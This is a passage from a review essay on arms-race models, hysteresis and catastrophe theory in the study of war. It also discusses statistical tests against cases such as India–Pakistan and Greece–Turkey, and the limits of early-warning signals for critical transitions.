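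His formula shows that this condition is demanding in the stag hunt. If the public forecast of the cost has a standard error of 1, a single equilibrium is guaranteed only if the standard error of private estimates is below about 0.43. Halving the forecast's standard error to 0.5 lowers this limit to about 0.11. Better public information therefore makes hysteresis more likely, unless private information improves much faster.

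If the standard errors are 0.5 for the forecast and 0.3 for private estimates, two equilibria exist when the forecast is between about 4.2 and 7.8. If governments keep to the equilibrium they played last, a race starts when the forecast falls to about 4.2 and ends only when it rises to about 7.8. This hysteresis is smaller than when both governments knew the cost exactly, but still considerable. Published budgets, parades and weapons tests could all serve as public signals, so real rivals may have more than private estimates to go on.

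Contagion works differently in Baliga and Sjöström's model because the two nations' costs are independent, so a public signal can't reveal a shared cost. Contagion there depends on whether the costs that remain possible after the signal satisfy the multiplier condition.

Repeating the game does not by itself bring back hysteresis. Yildiz describes a 2001 model by Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner in which conditions drift at random and players get occasional chances to change their action. If conditions drift in small steps and the chances come often enough, players always choose the risk-dominant action, whatever they did before.

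History matters more when players learn from it. In a 2007 model by Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, people repeatedly decide whether to attack a regime of unknown strength. If the regime survives the first attack, everyone learns that it is not very weak. Attacks may then stop for good or resume after a quiet period, and for some starting beliefs several such sequences are equilibria. Similarly, rivals that got through one crisis without racing would have learned something about each other, so a second crisis of the same size could end differently.

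Yildiz also summarises his 2019 work with Morris, in which the conditions common to all players occasionally undergo large changes while private differences stay small. After a small change, several equilibria usually remain possible, so players can continue as before. A large shock leaves only one reasonable action if it favours the risk-dominant one. Players can therefore continue as before when conditions change gradually, even if a sudden change to the same conditions would have made them switch.

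### A race that stops at deterrence

All these games reduce arming to a single yes-or-no choice. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011), a draft paper, lets two states build arms one unit at a time, keep what they have built, and attack in any period. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least m times as many arms as its victim. Two identical states that value conquest enough, and can afford the race, build until neither could win by secretly adding one more unit, which happens when each has the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(m − 1).

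This level changes in steps as m changes. It is 1 unit each when m = 3, 2 when m = 2, 3 when m = 1.5 and 11 when m = 1.1. Between steps, a change in m has no effect. The steps arise because arms come in whole units, not because the states jump between two equilibria. Each value of m gives one stopping point on this path.

A change in the value of conquest can cause a larger jump. Suppose building a unit costs half a state's income for one period, and each state values income in the next period at 90% of income now. If conquest would add less than about 5.6% to the winner's income, having no arms is stable. Just above that figure, each state builds up to the stopping point, which is 11 units if m = 1.1. Fearon calls having no arms the only efficient outcome below the 5.6% threshold, but other outcomes are possible because a state that expects its rival to build will also build. A single unit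 is enough to conquer an unarmed neighbour. Weakly ambitious states therefore face something like a stag hunt even in this model.

Fearon's states may fight at the outset if racing to the stopping point would cost too much. This is more likely when m is close to 1, because an advantage for the attacker lengthens the race. In another version of the model, one state is greedy and the other only wants security. Whenever their race ends peacefully, the security-seeking state has at least as many arms as the greedy one, so a large arsenal is poor evidence of aggressive aims.

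Arms in the model never wear out, which makes a build-up hard to reverse for a reason unrelated to hysteresis. Fearon keeps m fixed, but suppose it fell to 1.1 for a few years and then returned to 2. Two units each would again be enough for deterrence, but each state would still have 11. We would have to check whether governments replaced these weapons as they aged to tell leftover stock from a second stable level of arms.

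## Tests against the record of wars and rivalries

Some wars start suddenly and others build up gradually, although the conditions that supposedly cause them change smoothly in both cases. In *Catastrophe Theory and the Study of War*, Holt, Job and Markus (1978) argued that existing methods did not account for this, and used the butterfly catastrophe to interpret the two world wars.

### The world wars as paths on one surface

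The model's state variable was the level of violence in the international system. The conditions affecting it included the level of arms, the tightness of alliances and the differences between states. Arms are therefore a cause in this model, whereas in Richardson's they are the outcome.

The two world wars are hard to explain with a single theory. The first began and ended suddenly, while the second began and ended more gradually. Historians blame the first partly on an arms race and a tight system of alliances, and the second partly on the lack of tight alliances and the failure of Germany's opponents to rearm. A folded surface can fit both wars, because one path may cross a fold and jump while another goes around it and climbs gradually.

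Holt, a political scientist, later explained the method in a report that Johnson and Lacher (1983) compiled for the US Navy. The study is an interpretation, with no estimated equation. Holt and his co-authors described only qualitatively how five variables changed over time. For example, they could not measure how tight alliances were in 1910 or 1936, but were confident that alliances were tighter in 1910. They also had no theory of how the control factors move, and Holt did not claim to have explained the wars.

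Holt nevertheless thought it would have been easy to show that the butterfly was the wrong surface, because very few sets of paths would have met its requirements. This is hard to accept, because with two wars, four control factors and no fixed units, the researcher has much freedom to decide where each path runs.

He compares the exercise to Kepler's discovery that Mars moves in an ellipse. The orbit differs from a circle by only 858 parts in 100,000, so a circle would have accounted for over 99% of the variation and still been wrong. Kepler could reject the circle because he had accurate observations of Mars, but Holt and his colleagues had no comparable measurements that would let them reject a different surface.

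The description has consequences that others could check against a larger set of wars. One is that when alliances are tight, major wars break out over smaller differences at low levels of arms than at high levels.

### India and Pakistan, 1948–1973

Rummel went further and fitted a butterfly to yearly data. In his theory, peace rests on expectations that once matched the balance of power between two countries. The balance shifts while the expectations stay the same, until some minor event brings the arrangement down. He names four conditions that affect how intense the resulting conflict is, and measures them as follows:

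| Condition | Meaning | Measure for India and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Power transition | Capabilities shift towards the country that dislikes the status quo | India's defence spending minus Pakistan's |
| Gap | Expectations no longer match the balance of power | Cooperation that a regression on political changes, UN votes and defence spending fails to predict |
| Joint freedom | Both countries have civil, political and economic liberties | A combined rating of political freedom |
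| Joint power projection | Each country can reach the other with its forces | Set to zero because of the long shared border |

The butterfly can have three stable states, but Rummel saw no use for the middle one. He worked with a part of the surface that has only two, peace and conflict. His equation for the yearly change in conflict is

Zₜ₊₁ − Zₜ = b₀ + b₁P + b₂GZₜ + b₃FZₜ² + b₅Zₜ⁵ + error

Z is the logarithm of conflict intensity, and P, G and F are the power transition, the gap and joint freedom in year t. All four are measured from their lowest values in the period. The term with b₄ drops out because joint power projection is zero. Rummel replaced all the data with two-year moving averages, and estimated one equation for India's conduct towards Pakistan and another for Pakistan's towards India. The equations explain 42% to 47% of the variance in the change of conflict intensity, which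 he considered a good fit for such noisy data.

The data were noisy. The conflict scale, which other researchers had compiled, gives an accusation a weight of 16 and a war a weight of 102, so seven accusations count for more than a war. The gap is also a doubtful measure. A regression can err by predicting too much cooperation or too little, but Rummel's measure treats one error as a large gap and the other as a small one. Still, as he expected, the gap rose sharply before the wars of 1965 and 1971, peaked at about the time of each war and then fell steeply.

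Rummel also checked whether each condition was related to conflict in the direction that his theory predicts. The three conditions each appear in two equations, which gives six signs, and five of them matched the prediction. Chance alone would produce at least five matches 11% of the time. He notes that the probability falls to 3% if the one contrary sign is left out because its coefficient was close to zero, but dropping a failure after seeing the results would make any theory look better. Both calculations also assume that the signs are independent, which they are not, because the two equations use the same two countries and defence budgets.

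A more serious problem is that Rummel chose the form of his model and tested it on the same few years. Of the two main conditions, he had provisionally expected the gap to enter on its own, like a normal factor, and the power transition to multiply the level of conflict, like a splitting factor. He swapped their roles because the reverse arrangement explained about 10 to 17 percentage points more of the variance. He allows this because the theory does not specify how the cusp lies for a particular pair of countries. The only alternative whose fit he discusses is the original arrangement, which is also a butterfly model. He does not compare his equation with a linear one.

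Rummel also acknowledged that India and Pakistan were in conflict from the start, and that their calmer periods were more like truces than settled peace. Only one of the 52 yearly points for the two countries lies on the side of stable peace, so the data provide almost no evidence about what it takes to disrupt or restore a stable peace. He recommended testing the model on pairs of countries that had experienced both extremes, such as the United States and Japan from 1920 to 1980, but he moved on to other work and never did so.

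The model also doesn't predict exactly when a jump should occur. Rummel calls his assumption the Maxwell rule, but he lets a jump happen anywhere in the region with two stable states and considers it more likely near the fold. This is reasonable for real countries, but it makes the model hard to refute, because an outbreak of war at almost any point in that region would fit it.

### How much pure noise would explain

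A fit of 42% to 47% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same kind of regression can also predict changes in pure noise. Suppose each year's value of Z is independent of the last and has variance s². An unusually high value will probably be followed by a lower one, and an unusually low value by a higher one. The present level therefore helps to predict the change, even though there are no folds and no equation of motion.

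The change Zₜ₊₁ − Zₜ has variance 2s², and its covariance with Zₜ is −s². The share of variance that a straight line explains is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

s⁴/(2s² × s²) = 1/2

With two-year averages, the level is (Zₜ + Zₜ₋₁)/2, which has variance s²/2. The change is (Zₜ₊₁ − Zₜ₋₁)/2, because the year that both averages share cancels out, and this also has variance s²/2. The covariance is −s²/4, so the share is

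(s⁴/16)/(s²/2 × s²/2) = 1/4

Regressing the change in a series on its starting level explains 50% of the variance in the change even when the series is pure noise, or 25% when the noise is averaged over two years. If successive values have a correlation of r, the share is (1 − r)/2, so it is smaller for conflicts that persist from year to year.

These figures do not apply directly to Rummel's equation, because the level Z appears there only in the terms GZ, FZ² and Z⁵, never alone. But these terms can stand in for Z, since neither the level nor the conditions fall below zero, and each term tends to be large when Z is large. If Z, G and F are independent and normally distributed, with means two standard deviations above zero, the three terms together capture about 70% of the variation in Z, so they explain about 18% of the change in pure noise after averaging.

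Chance raises the expected figure further in a short series. The 26 years yield 25 two-year averages and 24 changes, and the equation has four coefficients besides the constant, which brings the expected figure to roughly 30%. It could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower in any one sample. Rummel's 42% to 47% is higher than noise would be expected to produce, but not by much.

A linear rival would have made a fairer comparison:

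Zₜ₊₁ − Zₜ = c₀ + c₁P + c₂G + c₃F + c₄Zₜ + error

This equation has the same number of coefficients as Rummel's. It has a single equilibrium when conditions are constant, and that equilibrium is stable if c₄ is between −2 and 0. If this equation fitted the data as well as Rummel's, the data would give no reason to believe in two stable states.

The coefficients would be more informative than the overall fit. Rummel's equation can have two stable levels of conflict above zero, with an unstable one between them, only if the part without Z is positive, the coefficient of Z is negative, that of Z² is positive and that of Z⁵ is negative. An equation can explain a large share of the variance without meeting this condition. Rummel sketched the region with two stable states for each country, using cusp fits as a guide, but with only 24 changes the edges of such a region are bound to be uncertain.

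Averaging also obscures the jumps. If conflict goes from 1 to 9 in a single year, the two-year averages are 1, 5 and 9, which looks like a steady rise through a middle level that is inaccessible in a cusp model.

Rummel based his method partly on the work of the psychologist Stephen Guastello, who had developed similar regressions for catastrophe models. *An Examination of Least-Squares Regression Modeling of Catastrophe Theory* (Alexander, Herbert and colleagues, 1992) tested Guastello's approach on computer-generated data for which the underlying process was known. It concluded that the approach could not adequately distinguish a true catastrophe model from a true linear one. The paper did not examine Rummel's study, but he also regressed a change on powers of the starting level. Guastello kept working on regression and published the chapter *Catastrophe models with nonlinear regression*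 in 2011.

### Fitting a cusp against its rivals

The statistician Loren Cobb took a different route, which Rummel also drew on. Cobb added random shocks to the cusp equation. The state then never comes to rest, but over a long period it spends more time at some values than at others. In suitable units, the probability of finding it near x is proportional to

e^(−V(x)) = exp(ax + bx²/2 − x⁴/4)

V is the potential from the cusp model, so each valley in V becomes a peak in the probability. With b = 3 and a = 0, the probability has equal peaks at −1.73 and 1.73, and it is about a tenth as high at the hilltop in V between them.

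To fit this curve to data, a researcher treats a and b as weighted sums of measured variables and looks for the weights that make the observed states most probable. *Estimation Theory for the Cusp Model* sets out a method of this kind for survey research, intended to rescue catastrophe models from a reputation for "reckless speculation". *Gemcat*, by Oliva, Desarbo and colleagues, offers a method for any catastrophe model, including those with several state variables. Casetti (1997), in *Catastrophe Models and the Expansion Method*, complains that many applications were too simple and were never meant for statistical testing. He turns the constants of a simpler model into functions of outside variables to build a cusp that can be estimated, though he applies it to economic growth rather than war.

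The software that Grasman and colleagues wrote for the statistical language R builds on Cobb's approach and can make the comparison missing from Rummel's study, by fitting a straight line and an S-shaped logistic curve as alternatives to the cusp. The logistic curve is harder to distinguish from a cusp. If it is steep enough, most observations lie near the top or the bottom, and a small change in conditions moves the state from one to the other, as in a cusp. But a logistic curve has only one expected state for each set of conditions. The two models differ most in the middle of the range, where a cusp predicts high and low cases with few in between, while a logistic curve predicts intermediate values.

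If the cusp model fitted better, that would be good evidence of two modes under the same conditions, although the sample might still mix two kinds of country. Johnson and Lacher compare Cobb's curve with a mixture of two ordinary bell curves and conclude that the main difference may be one of viewpoint, since the mixture suggests two populations and the cusp suggests one population with two patterns of behaviour. Deciding which is right requires observing the same country in both patterns.

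Cobb's curve also does not account for past states, because it gives only the long-run probability of each state for given values of a and b. With b = 3 and a = 1, for example, the peak for racing is about 31 times as high as the peak for restraint, even though restraint is still a stable equilibrium. A country that had always been restrained could stay restrained for a long time if shocks were small, but the curve applies only once enough time has passed that the starting point no longer matters. A good fit therefore supports bistability, but testing for hysteresis requires data on the order of events.

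In the same report, the statistician Savage writes that useful data would come from observing one system at rest several times, under different values of the control factors. He thought that statisticians could develop the necessary techniques and that the main obstacle was finding suitable data. Such data are especially hard to get for war, since nobody can hold threat at a fixed level and wait for two rivals to settle.

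### Two levels of spending in Greece and Turkey

Military budgets come closer to what Savage had in mind, because governments set them every year in peace as well as war. Greece and Turkey, both NATO members, have long been rivals, but researchers who looked for a Richardson-type arms race between them had little success.

Smith, Sola and Spagnolo (2000), in *The Prisoners' Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, instead assumed that each country chooses either a high or a low level of military spending each year. They measured spending from 1958 to 1997 as a share of GDP, because the amounts themselves trend upwards and have no natural division into high and low.

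In their model, a country's share equals the average for its current regime plus a random error. Each year there is some probability of staying in the regime and some probability of switching. The researcher does not decide in advance which years are high. The method estimates the two averages, the size of the errors and the switching probabilities together, then works out how likely it is that each year belongs to each regime. Greece averaged 4.4% of GDP in the low regime and 6.5% in the high one, and Turkey 3.9% and 5.3%. The errors were typically about half a percentage point, so the regimes stand well apart. Most years fell clearly into one or the other:

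| Years | Greece | Turkey | Events around the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–1960 | Low | Low | – |
| 1961–1967 | Low | High | Military coup in Turkey |
| 1968–1973 | Low | Low | Military coup in Greece |
| 1974–1983 | High | High | Invasion of Cyprus |
| 1984–1988 | High | Low | End of military rule in Turkey |
| 1989–1997 | Low | Low | End of the Cold War |

The tests suggest that the two rivals were not moving together between restraint and a race, although the pattern looks that way at first. Smith and colleagues compared a model in which each country's chance of switching depended on what the other was doing with one that left out that link. Leaving it out did not make the fit significantly worse. The test statistic was 9.2, below the 15.5 needed to reject independence at the 5% level. They also tested tit-for-tat, in which one country copies what the other did the year before, and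 rejected it at the 1% level whichever country was treated as the follower.

Both regimes were persistent. Greece had a 0.96 probability of staying in the high regime for another year and a 0.95 probability of staying in the low one. For Turkey, the probabilities were 0.86 and 0.93. Smith and colleagues attribute this persistence to political and bureaucratic inertia inside each country. If they are right, the two levels do not come from the mechanism in the arms equations or the stag hunt, where one side's racing sustains the other's.

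The evidence for independence is weaker than it seems, however. Greek spending changed regime only twice in 40 years and Turkish spending four times, so there are few switches to show whether one country influenced the other. Tit-for-tat is also an extreme form of influence, in which the follower always copies the leader. A government that was only somewhat more likely to raise spending after its rival did would not fit that rule, but its choices would still be strategic complements.

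The joint rise in 1974 is especially hard to interpret. If the two countries switched independently with the estimated probabilities, the chance of both moving up in any year that began with both low would be 0.05 × 0.07, or 0.35%. The data include 17 such years that are followed by another year of data, so the chance of at least one joint rise is about 6%. That isn't small enough to rule out coincidence, but the Cyprus crisis is an obvious common cause and may have pushed both countries up without either responding to the other's budget.

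The model also does not show that each country had two stable levels of spending under the same conditions, because it contains no measure of threat. Suppose a government spends in proportion to the threat it faces, and the threat rises abruptly in 1974 and falls abruptly in 1989. Its spending will have persistent, clearly separated high and low regimes, even though there is only one equilibrium at any time.

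Later work has not removed these difficulties. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?*, found some evidence that the two countries' spending is cointegrated, meaning that the two series keep to a long-run relationship even though each wanders. But the relationship was not the one Richardson's arms race implies. Şahin and Özsoy (2008) applied the switching approach to data up to 2004. The seven additional years help, but they are unlikely to add many switches because regimes last a decade or two.

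### What would show hysteresis

To find hysteresis in military spending, researchers would have to compare the level of threat at which spending jumps up with the level at which it drops back. They would need a measure of threat that is not derived from the spending itself, and a country whose spending has jumped at least once in each direction.

One way to test for hysteresis is to let the switching probabilities in Smith and colleagues' model depend on measured threat. Suppose threat runs from 0 to 10. If there is a single threshold at 5, a low-spending government will soon switch to high spending when threat is at 6, and a high-spending one will soon switch to low spending when it is at 4. If instead spending jumps up at 7 and down at 3, both regimes will last when threat is between 3 and 7. Evidence of hysteresis would therefore be a range of threat over which governments stay at whichever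 level of spending they started from.

Slow decisions can produce a similar pattern. Suppose the only threshold is at 5, but a government takes two years to change its budget. If threat rises by one unit a year, it will have reached 7 by the time spending jumps. If threat then falls at the same speed, spending will drop when threat is at 3. This gap of 4 comes entirely from the delay, and equals twice the delay multiplied by the speed at which threat changes. If threat moves a quarter as fast, the gap shrinks to 1. If the gap of 4 instead lay between two folds, it would stay close to 4 however slowly threat changed, as long as random shocks were too small to shift spending early. Researchers could therefore distinguish the two explanations by comparing rivalries in which threat changed quickly with others in which it changed slowly.

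An unmeasured cause that lasts for years is harder to rule out. If a hawkish party comes to power during a crisis and keeps spending high after the crisis ends, measured threat will be lower when spending falls than when it rose, even if the budget has only one equilibrium under each party. The most convincing case would be a brief external scare that ended completely and left the government, the alliances and the cost of arms as they were. If spending then stayed high for much longer than a budget takes to adjust, a second stable level of spending would be the natural explanation.

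A single case could still be a coincidence. The same threat may alarm one country but not another, so a test that pools countries must compare each country's upward threshold with its own downward threshold. If there were no hysteresis, and delays had been allowed for, the upward threshold would be the higher of the two about half the time, and the probability of finding it higher in all of five complete cycles would be about 3%. Between 1958 and 1997, Greece went through one complete cycle and Turkey through two.

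## Warning signs before a jump

A rivalry close to a fold can look almost as calm as one far from it. In the cusp model with b = 3, restraint shifts only from −1.73 to −1.53 during the first half of the rise in a that ends in a jump. The rivals' recovery from small disturbances, such as a border incident or an unexpectedly large budget, changes more. The effects fade quickly when the rivalry is far from the fold but more slowly as it gets closer, which is known as critical slowing down. Because this happens near every fold, researchers hope to use it as a warning even when they do not know a system's equations.

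### Recovery, variance and correlation

Near the bottom of a valley, a small deviation y from equilibrium shrinks at a rate proportional to its size:

dy/dt = −ry

The recovery rate r measures how sharply the valley curves upwards. In the cusp model it equals 3x² − b, which is zero at the fold, where x² = b/3.

Real rivals never quite come to rest, because small shocks of some strength s keep disturbing them. In a short time dt, the shocks add s²dt to the variance of y, while recovery removes 2r dt times the existing variance. The two balance when

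variance = s²/(2r)

Over a time d, recovery shrinks any deviation to e^(−rd) times its original size. New shocks are independent of the old deviation, so the correlation between readings a time d apart is also e^(−rd). As the recovery rate r falls towards zero, the variance grows without limit and the correlation approaches one.

The table applies these formulas to restraint with b = 3, and adds the height of the hill that separates restraint from racing:

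| a | Recovery rate | Variance (1 at a = 0) | Correlation between readings 0.25 apart | Height of the hill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 1.9 | 1.16 | 5.2 | 0.75 | 0.024 |
| 1.99 | 0.35 | 17 | 0.92 | 0.0008 |

Most of the change in variance and correlation comes just before the fold. There, r is approximately 2√(3(2 − a)), so halving 2 − a, the remaining distance, lowers r by only 29%.

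Under this square-root law, r² falls roughly in a straight line as a rises. In the example, r² is 36 at a = 0 and 16.3 at a = 1. A line through those two points reaches zero at a = 1.83, a little below the true fold at 2. An analyst who could measure both threat and recovery accurately enough could therefore estimate where the fold lies when threat is only halfway there, provided that nothing pushed the rivals out of restraint first.

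### Shocks can cause the jump first

Halfway to the fold, variance has risen by about half, but the hill has lost almost two-thirds of its height. The height matters far more for a jump, because the average time that random shocks take to push the state over the hill depends on it exponentially. An approximation due to the physicist Hendrik Kramers puts the average wait at

(2π/√(r r′)) × e^(2H/s²)

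where H is the height of the hill and r′ is the rate at which a small deviation from the hilltop grows.

With shocks of strength s = 0.7, the state at a = 0 typically strays about 0.2 from restraint, but it must move 1.73 to reach the hilltop. The average wait for a jump is about 15,000 units of time at a = 0 and about 50 at a = 1. If a rises by 0.01 per unit of time, the rivals have an even chance of jumping before a reaches about 1.1, when variance is less than 60% above its starting value. In roughly nine cases out of ten, they jump before a reaches 1.41, the point at which variance doubles. Such a jump can happen without a fold if there is a second valley and the hill is low enough.

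When conditions change faster, shocks have less time to cause a jump. If *a* rises ten times as fast, only about one pair in five jumps before variance has doubled, and the rest give a clearer signal.

Morrison, Kutz and Gabbay (2022), in *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network*, connect this to a dispute about 1914. Thompson thinks Europe was so unstable that if one crisis had passed peacefully, another would soon have started the war. Lebow, like Levy and Mulligan, thinks the war depended on a Balkan crisis, and even on the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the most influential moderate in Austria-Hungary. In a model with two stable states, Thompson's Europe is just short of the fold, where almost any shock is enough to start a war, while Lebow's is further away, where it takes a large or well-aimed one. If Lebow is right, there may have been little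 slowing down to detect.

### Change that is too fast to follow

Speed can cause a jump as well. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, describe systems that tip because their equilibrium moves faster than they can follow, although it never disappears. In their simplest example,

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

μ is a positive constant and λ rises at a steady speed v. For any fixed λ, there is a stable equilibrium and an unstable one, always the same distance apart. Now let y = x + λ, which gives dy/dt = y² − μ + v. If v is below μ, the system follows its moving equilibrium at a constant distance behind it. If v is above μ, y has no equilibrium at all and the system runs away.

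An arms rivalry could tip like this if a new technology made each weapon more destructive, so that fewer weapons were enough to alarm the other side. As an invented example, let n be the level of arms that separates restraint from racing, and let

dx/dt = 3(x − n) − (x − n)³

Restraint is then 1.73 below n and equally stable wherever n lies. If n falls by 4 units at a speed of 1, the rivals cut their arms quickly enough to remain in restraint, but at a speed of 3 their arms are soon above the new n, so they race. The critical speed for a long, steady fall is 2. An analyst who calculated the recovery rate at each value of n would get 6 every time, and so would see no danger.

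In Morris and Yildiz's repeated games, sudden changes had a different effect from gradual ones. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) links critical slowing down to folds and treats jumps caused by shocks or by the speed of change separately.

A jump in one rivalry can also set off a jump in another. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) studies two linked systems and finds cases in which warning signs appear before the first jump but not before the second. A regional arms race triggered by a race between two great powers might be an example.

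### How many years of data

Suppose an analyst compares the variance in an early period with that in a later one, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the variance has doubled, 25 independent readings in each period give about an even chance of detecting the change, and an 80% chance requires about 52. If the variance has risen by half, as it has halfway to the fold, an even chance requires about 67 readings in each period. Changes in the correlation are harder to detect. An even chance of detecting the rise from 0.22 to 0.36 in the table above requires about 250 readings in each period.

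Military budgets are annual, so collecting 25 readings in each of two periods takes 50 years, which is longer than the Greek and Turkish series that Smith and colleagues studied. Even more years would be needed in practice, because successive budgets are not independent. For estimating variance, n readings with a correlation of c between neighbours provide only as much information as n(1 − c²)/(1 + c²) independent ones. If c is 0.5, it takes 42 budgets to match 25 independent readings, and if c is 0.9, it takes about 240. Since c rises as a fold approaches, each budget then provides less information.

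Taking readings more often helps only up to a point, because a period of length T provides at most about rT independent readings, where r is the rate of recovery from disturbances. Collecting 25 independent readings takes at least 50 years if budgets recover at a rate of 0.5 a year, but about two years if the tension after a diplomatic incident fades at a rate of one a month. News reports and records of political events are therefore more promising than budgets, provided that they reflect the same underlying rivalry.

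### The case for generic signals

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known argument that such signals could work in many fields. Laboratory experiments with lasers and nerve cells had already confirmed that recovery slows near a critical point. Climate records also showed that correlation had increased before each of eight abrupt changes in the distant past. The review also describes signs that do not depend on slowing down. Fluctuations may become lopsided, because the state lingers on the side nearer the hilltop. If shocks are strong, the system may also "flicker" between its two states before settling in the new one.

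Scheffer and colleagues warned that shocks often cause a jump well before the fold, so the signals give little idea of when it will happen. The same signals can also appear, in weaker form, as a system approaches a steep but continuous change. A government could therefore observe real slowing down before a change that it could reverse just by restoring the old conditions. In finance, traders profit from any predictable pattern and so remove it. Warnings of war could also change the chance of war, and could even raise it, since a government that expects war may arm for it.

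Since then, the signals have often worked less well than hoped. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, review evidence that some systems jump without slowing down and others slow down without jumping. The 2009 review cites rising variance in brain activity minutes before an epileptic seizure, but a later paper is titled *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019). A paper on lakes, a favourite example of systems with two stable states, is titled *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

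The ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings measured how often the signals fail. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), they used three series that led up to a collapse or another abrupt change: a simulated population, water fleas in a laboratory tank, and an Antarctic ice core that records the start of a glaciation. They fitted two models to each series, one stable and one approaching a fold, and generated 500 new series from each model. They then counted how often a rising trend in variance distinguished the stable model's series from the other's. They also tried a method that compares how well the two models fit.

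| Series | Readings | Approaching folds caught, at 5% false alarms: variance | Same: model comparison | False alarms when catching 90%: variance | Same: model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

Rising variance was no better than guessing for the water fleas and the ice core, since an alarm that sounds at random 5% of the time also catches 5% of approaching folds. The ice core result is a particular problem for the case made in 2009, because the glaciation came from the same study as the eight climate changes. Comparing models works much better, but its perfect score on the ice core depends on one of the two models being approximately right, and both could easily be wrong for a military rivalry.

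### The selection error

Researchers usually test warning signals on past jumps, because they know where to look. Boettiger and Hastings show in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) that this makes the signals seem better than they are. They simulated animal populations under constant conditions, so that no fold was approaching, and picked out the 266 that collapsed by chance. In the 500 readings before each collapse, variance and correlation tended to rise more than in the simulations as a whole.

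This is because a population can collapse by chance only through a run of bad luck. During that run, each reading is close to the last one and far from the average, which raises both correlation and variance. A researcher who studied only the collapses would wrongly conclude that the population had been losing stability. The fallacy in the title is to confuse the probability of a signal given a jump with the probability of a jump given a signal. A follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), adds that any unusually large chance deviation is equally misleading, even if the system then returns to normal.

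The remedy is to include cases in which no jump occurred. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) tests whether the signals separate honey bee colonies that later collapse from those that survive, and concludes that they give no actionable warning. For wars, the equivalent would be to compare the years before 1914 with crises that ended peacefully. Without such a comparison, finding that tension rose before a war is only weak evidence that rising tension is a warning sign.

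The same problem affects studies of earlier societies. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* gives plausible reasons why an established way of life might be a stable state: an elite benefits from it, people are reluctant to abandon what they have invested in, and it is hard to disagree with the majority. But if researchers choose periods because a transformation followed, they need to check how often similar signals appeared with no transformation afterwards. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, also about the US Southwest, notes that social scientists have rarely looked for these signals.

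### The four decades before 1914

Morrison, Kutz and Gabbay ran one of the few direct tests for slowing down before a war. In their model, each pair of states has a tie, positive for friends and negative for enemies. One force, of strength β, pulls every tie back towards its usual value. Another force pushes states to side with the friends of their friends and the enemies of their enemies, and α is their sensitivity to this pressure.

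A simplified version shows where the fold lies. Let z be the strength of the main pattern in the network, which in 1913 was the division into two hostile alliances, and let z₀ be its usual strength. Then, approximately,

dz/dt = −β(z − z₀) + αz²

This has a stable equilibrium, which represents peace, only while z₀ is below β/(4α). Above that value, the division reinforces itself and grows until it reaches a ceiling, which represents general war. In simulations of the full model, Morrison and colleagues found that the recovery rate falls in proportion to the square root of the distance to the fold, as theory predicts.

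They then looked at Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia in the four decades before the First World War. They treated alliances and long-standing rivalries as the equilibrium and military disputes as disturbances, and measured how quickly the network recovered after each dispute. Recovery rates varied greatly and did not fall consistently as the war approached.

This result is weaker evidence against a fold than it might seem. With the values Morrison and colleagues use for 1913, β = 1, α = 0.03 and z₀ = 6.01, the simplified equation gives a recovery rate of √(1 − 4 × 0.03 × 6.01), or about 0.53. Without any pressure to take sides, the rate would be 1. So even if that pressure had grown from nothing over the four decades, the recovery rate would have fallen by only about half, and noisy data on occasional disputes could easily hide such a change. The network also leaves out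 smaller states, including Serbia. Morrison and colleagues cite earlier work by Midlarsky, who included lesser powers and found that unresolved disputes accumulated before 1914. Slower recovery would produce such an accumulation, but this finding also concerns a period chosen because a war followed.

### News, events and false alarms

Studies of news reports have been more encouraging. *Saving Human Lives* (2014) reports that the probability of an interstate war starting within three months increases with the weekly change in the number of conflict-related news items and with the variability of that number over the previous year. The paper relates the finding about variability to the theory of critical transitions, but a simpler explanation is possible. Counts of events usually vary more when they are higher, so if crises generate a lot of news and some lead to war, variability will help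 to predict war even without a fold.

*Using Cluster Analysis* looks for phase changes in records of political events. Events within a phase resemble one another and form clusters, which begin to "stretch" before a new phase starts. Simulated data with the same mean, variance and autocorrelation did not show this pattern in the same way. Such data are a better comparison than pure noise, because any persistent rivalry would differ from pure noise, but the comparison does not show how often clusters stretch without a phase change following.

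Other methods predict conflict without looking for a loss of stability. *Can machine learning help policymakers detect conflict?*, an article from the Barcelona School of Economics, describes a model by Mueller and Rauh that predicts conflict from the topics of newspaper articles. Before a conflict, newspapers report more on subjects such as conflict itself and less on economics or legal procedures. The model predicts about 80% of civil war onsets.

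How useful that is depends on the rate of false alarms and on how rare the event is. If a method catches a share h of crises, gives a false alarm in a share f of quiet periods, and crises occur in a share p of all periods, then the share of alarms that are correct is

hp/(hp + f(1 − p))

Tikuisis, Carment and Samy, in *Prediction of Intrastate Conflict Using State Structural Factors and Events Data*, found crises in about 6% of half-month periods across 25 countries. At that rate, if a method caught 80% of crises and gave false alarms in 20% of quiet periods, about 20% of its alarms would be correct. If crises occurred in only 1% of periods, 4% would be. The variance signal from the simulated population has a false-alarm rate of 5% but catches only 25% of crises. Its alarms would be correct about as often, 24% and 5% of the time at the same two crisis rates. Wars between great powers are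 much rarer than either rate, so nearly every alarm for one would be false.

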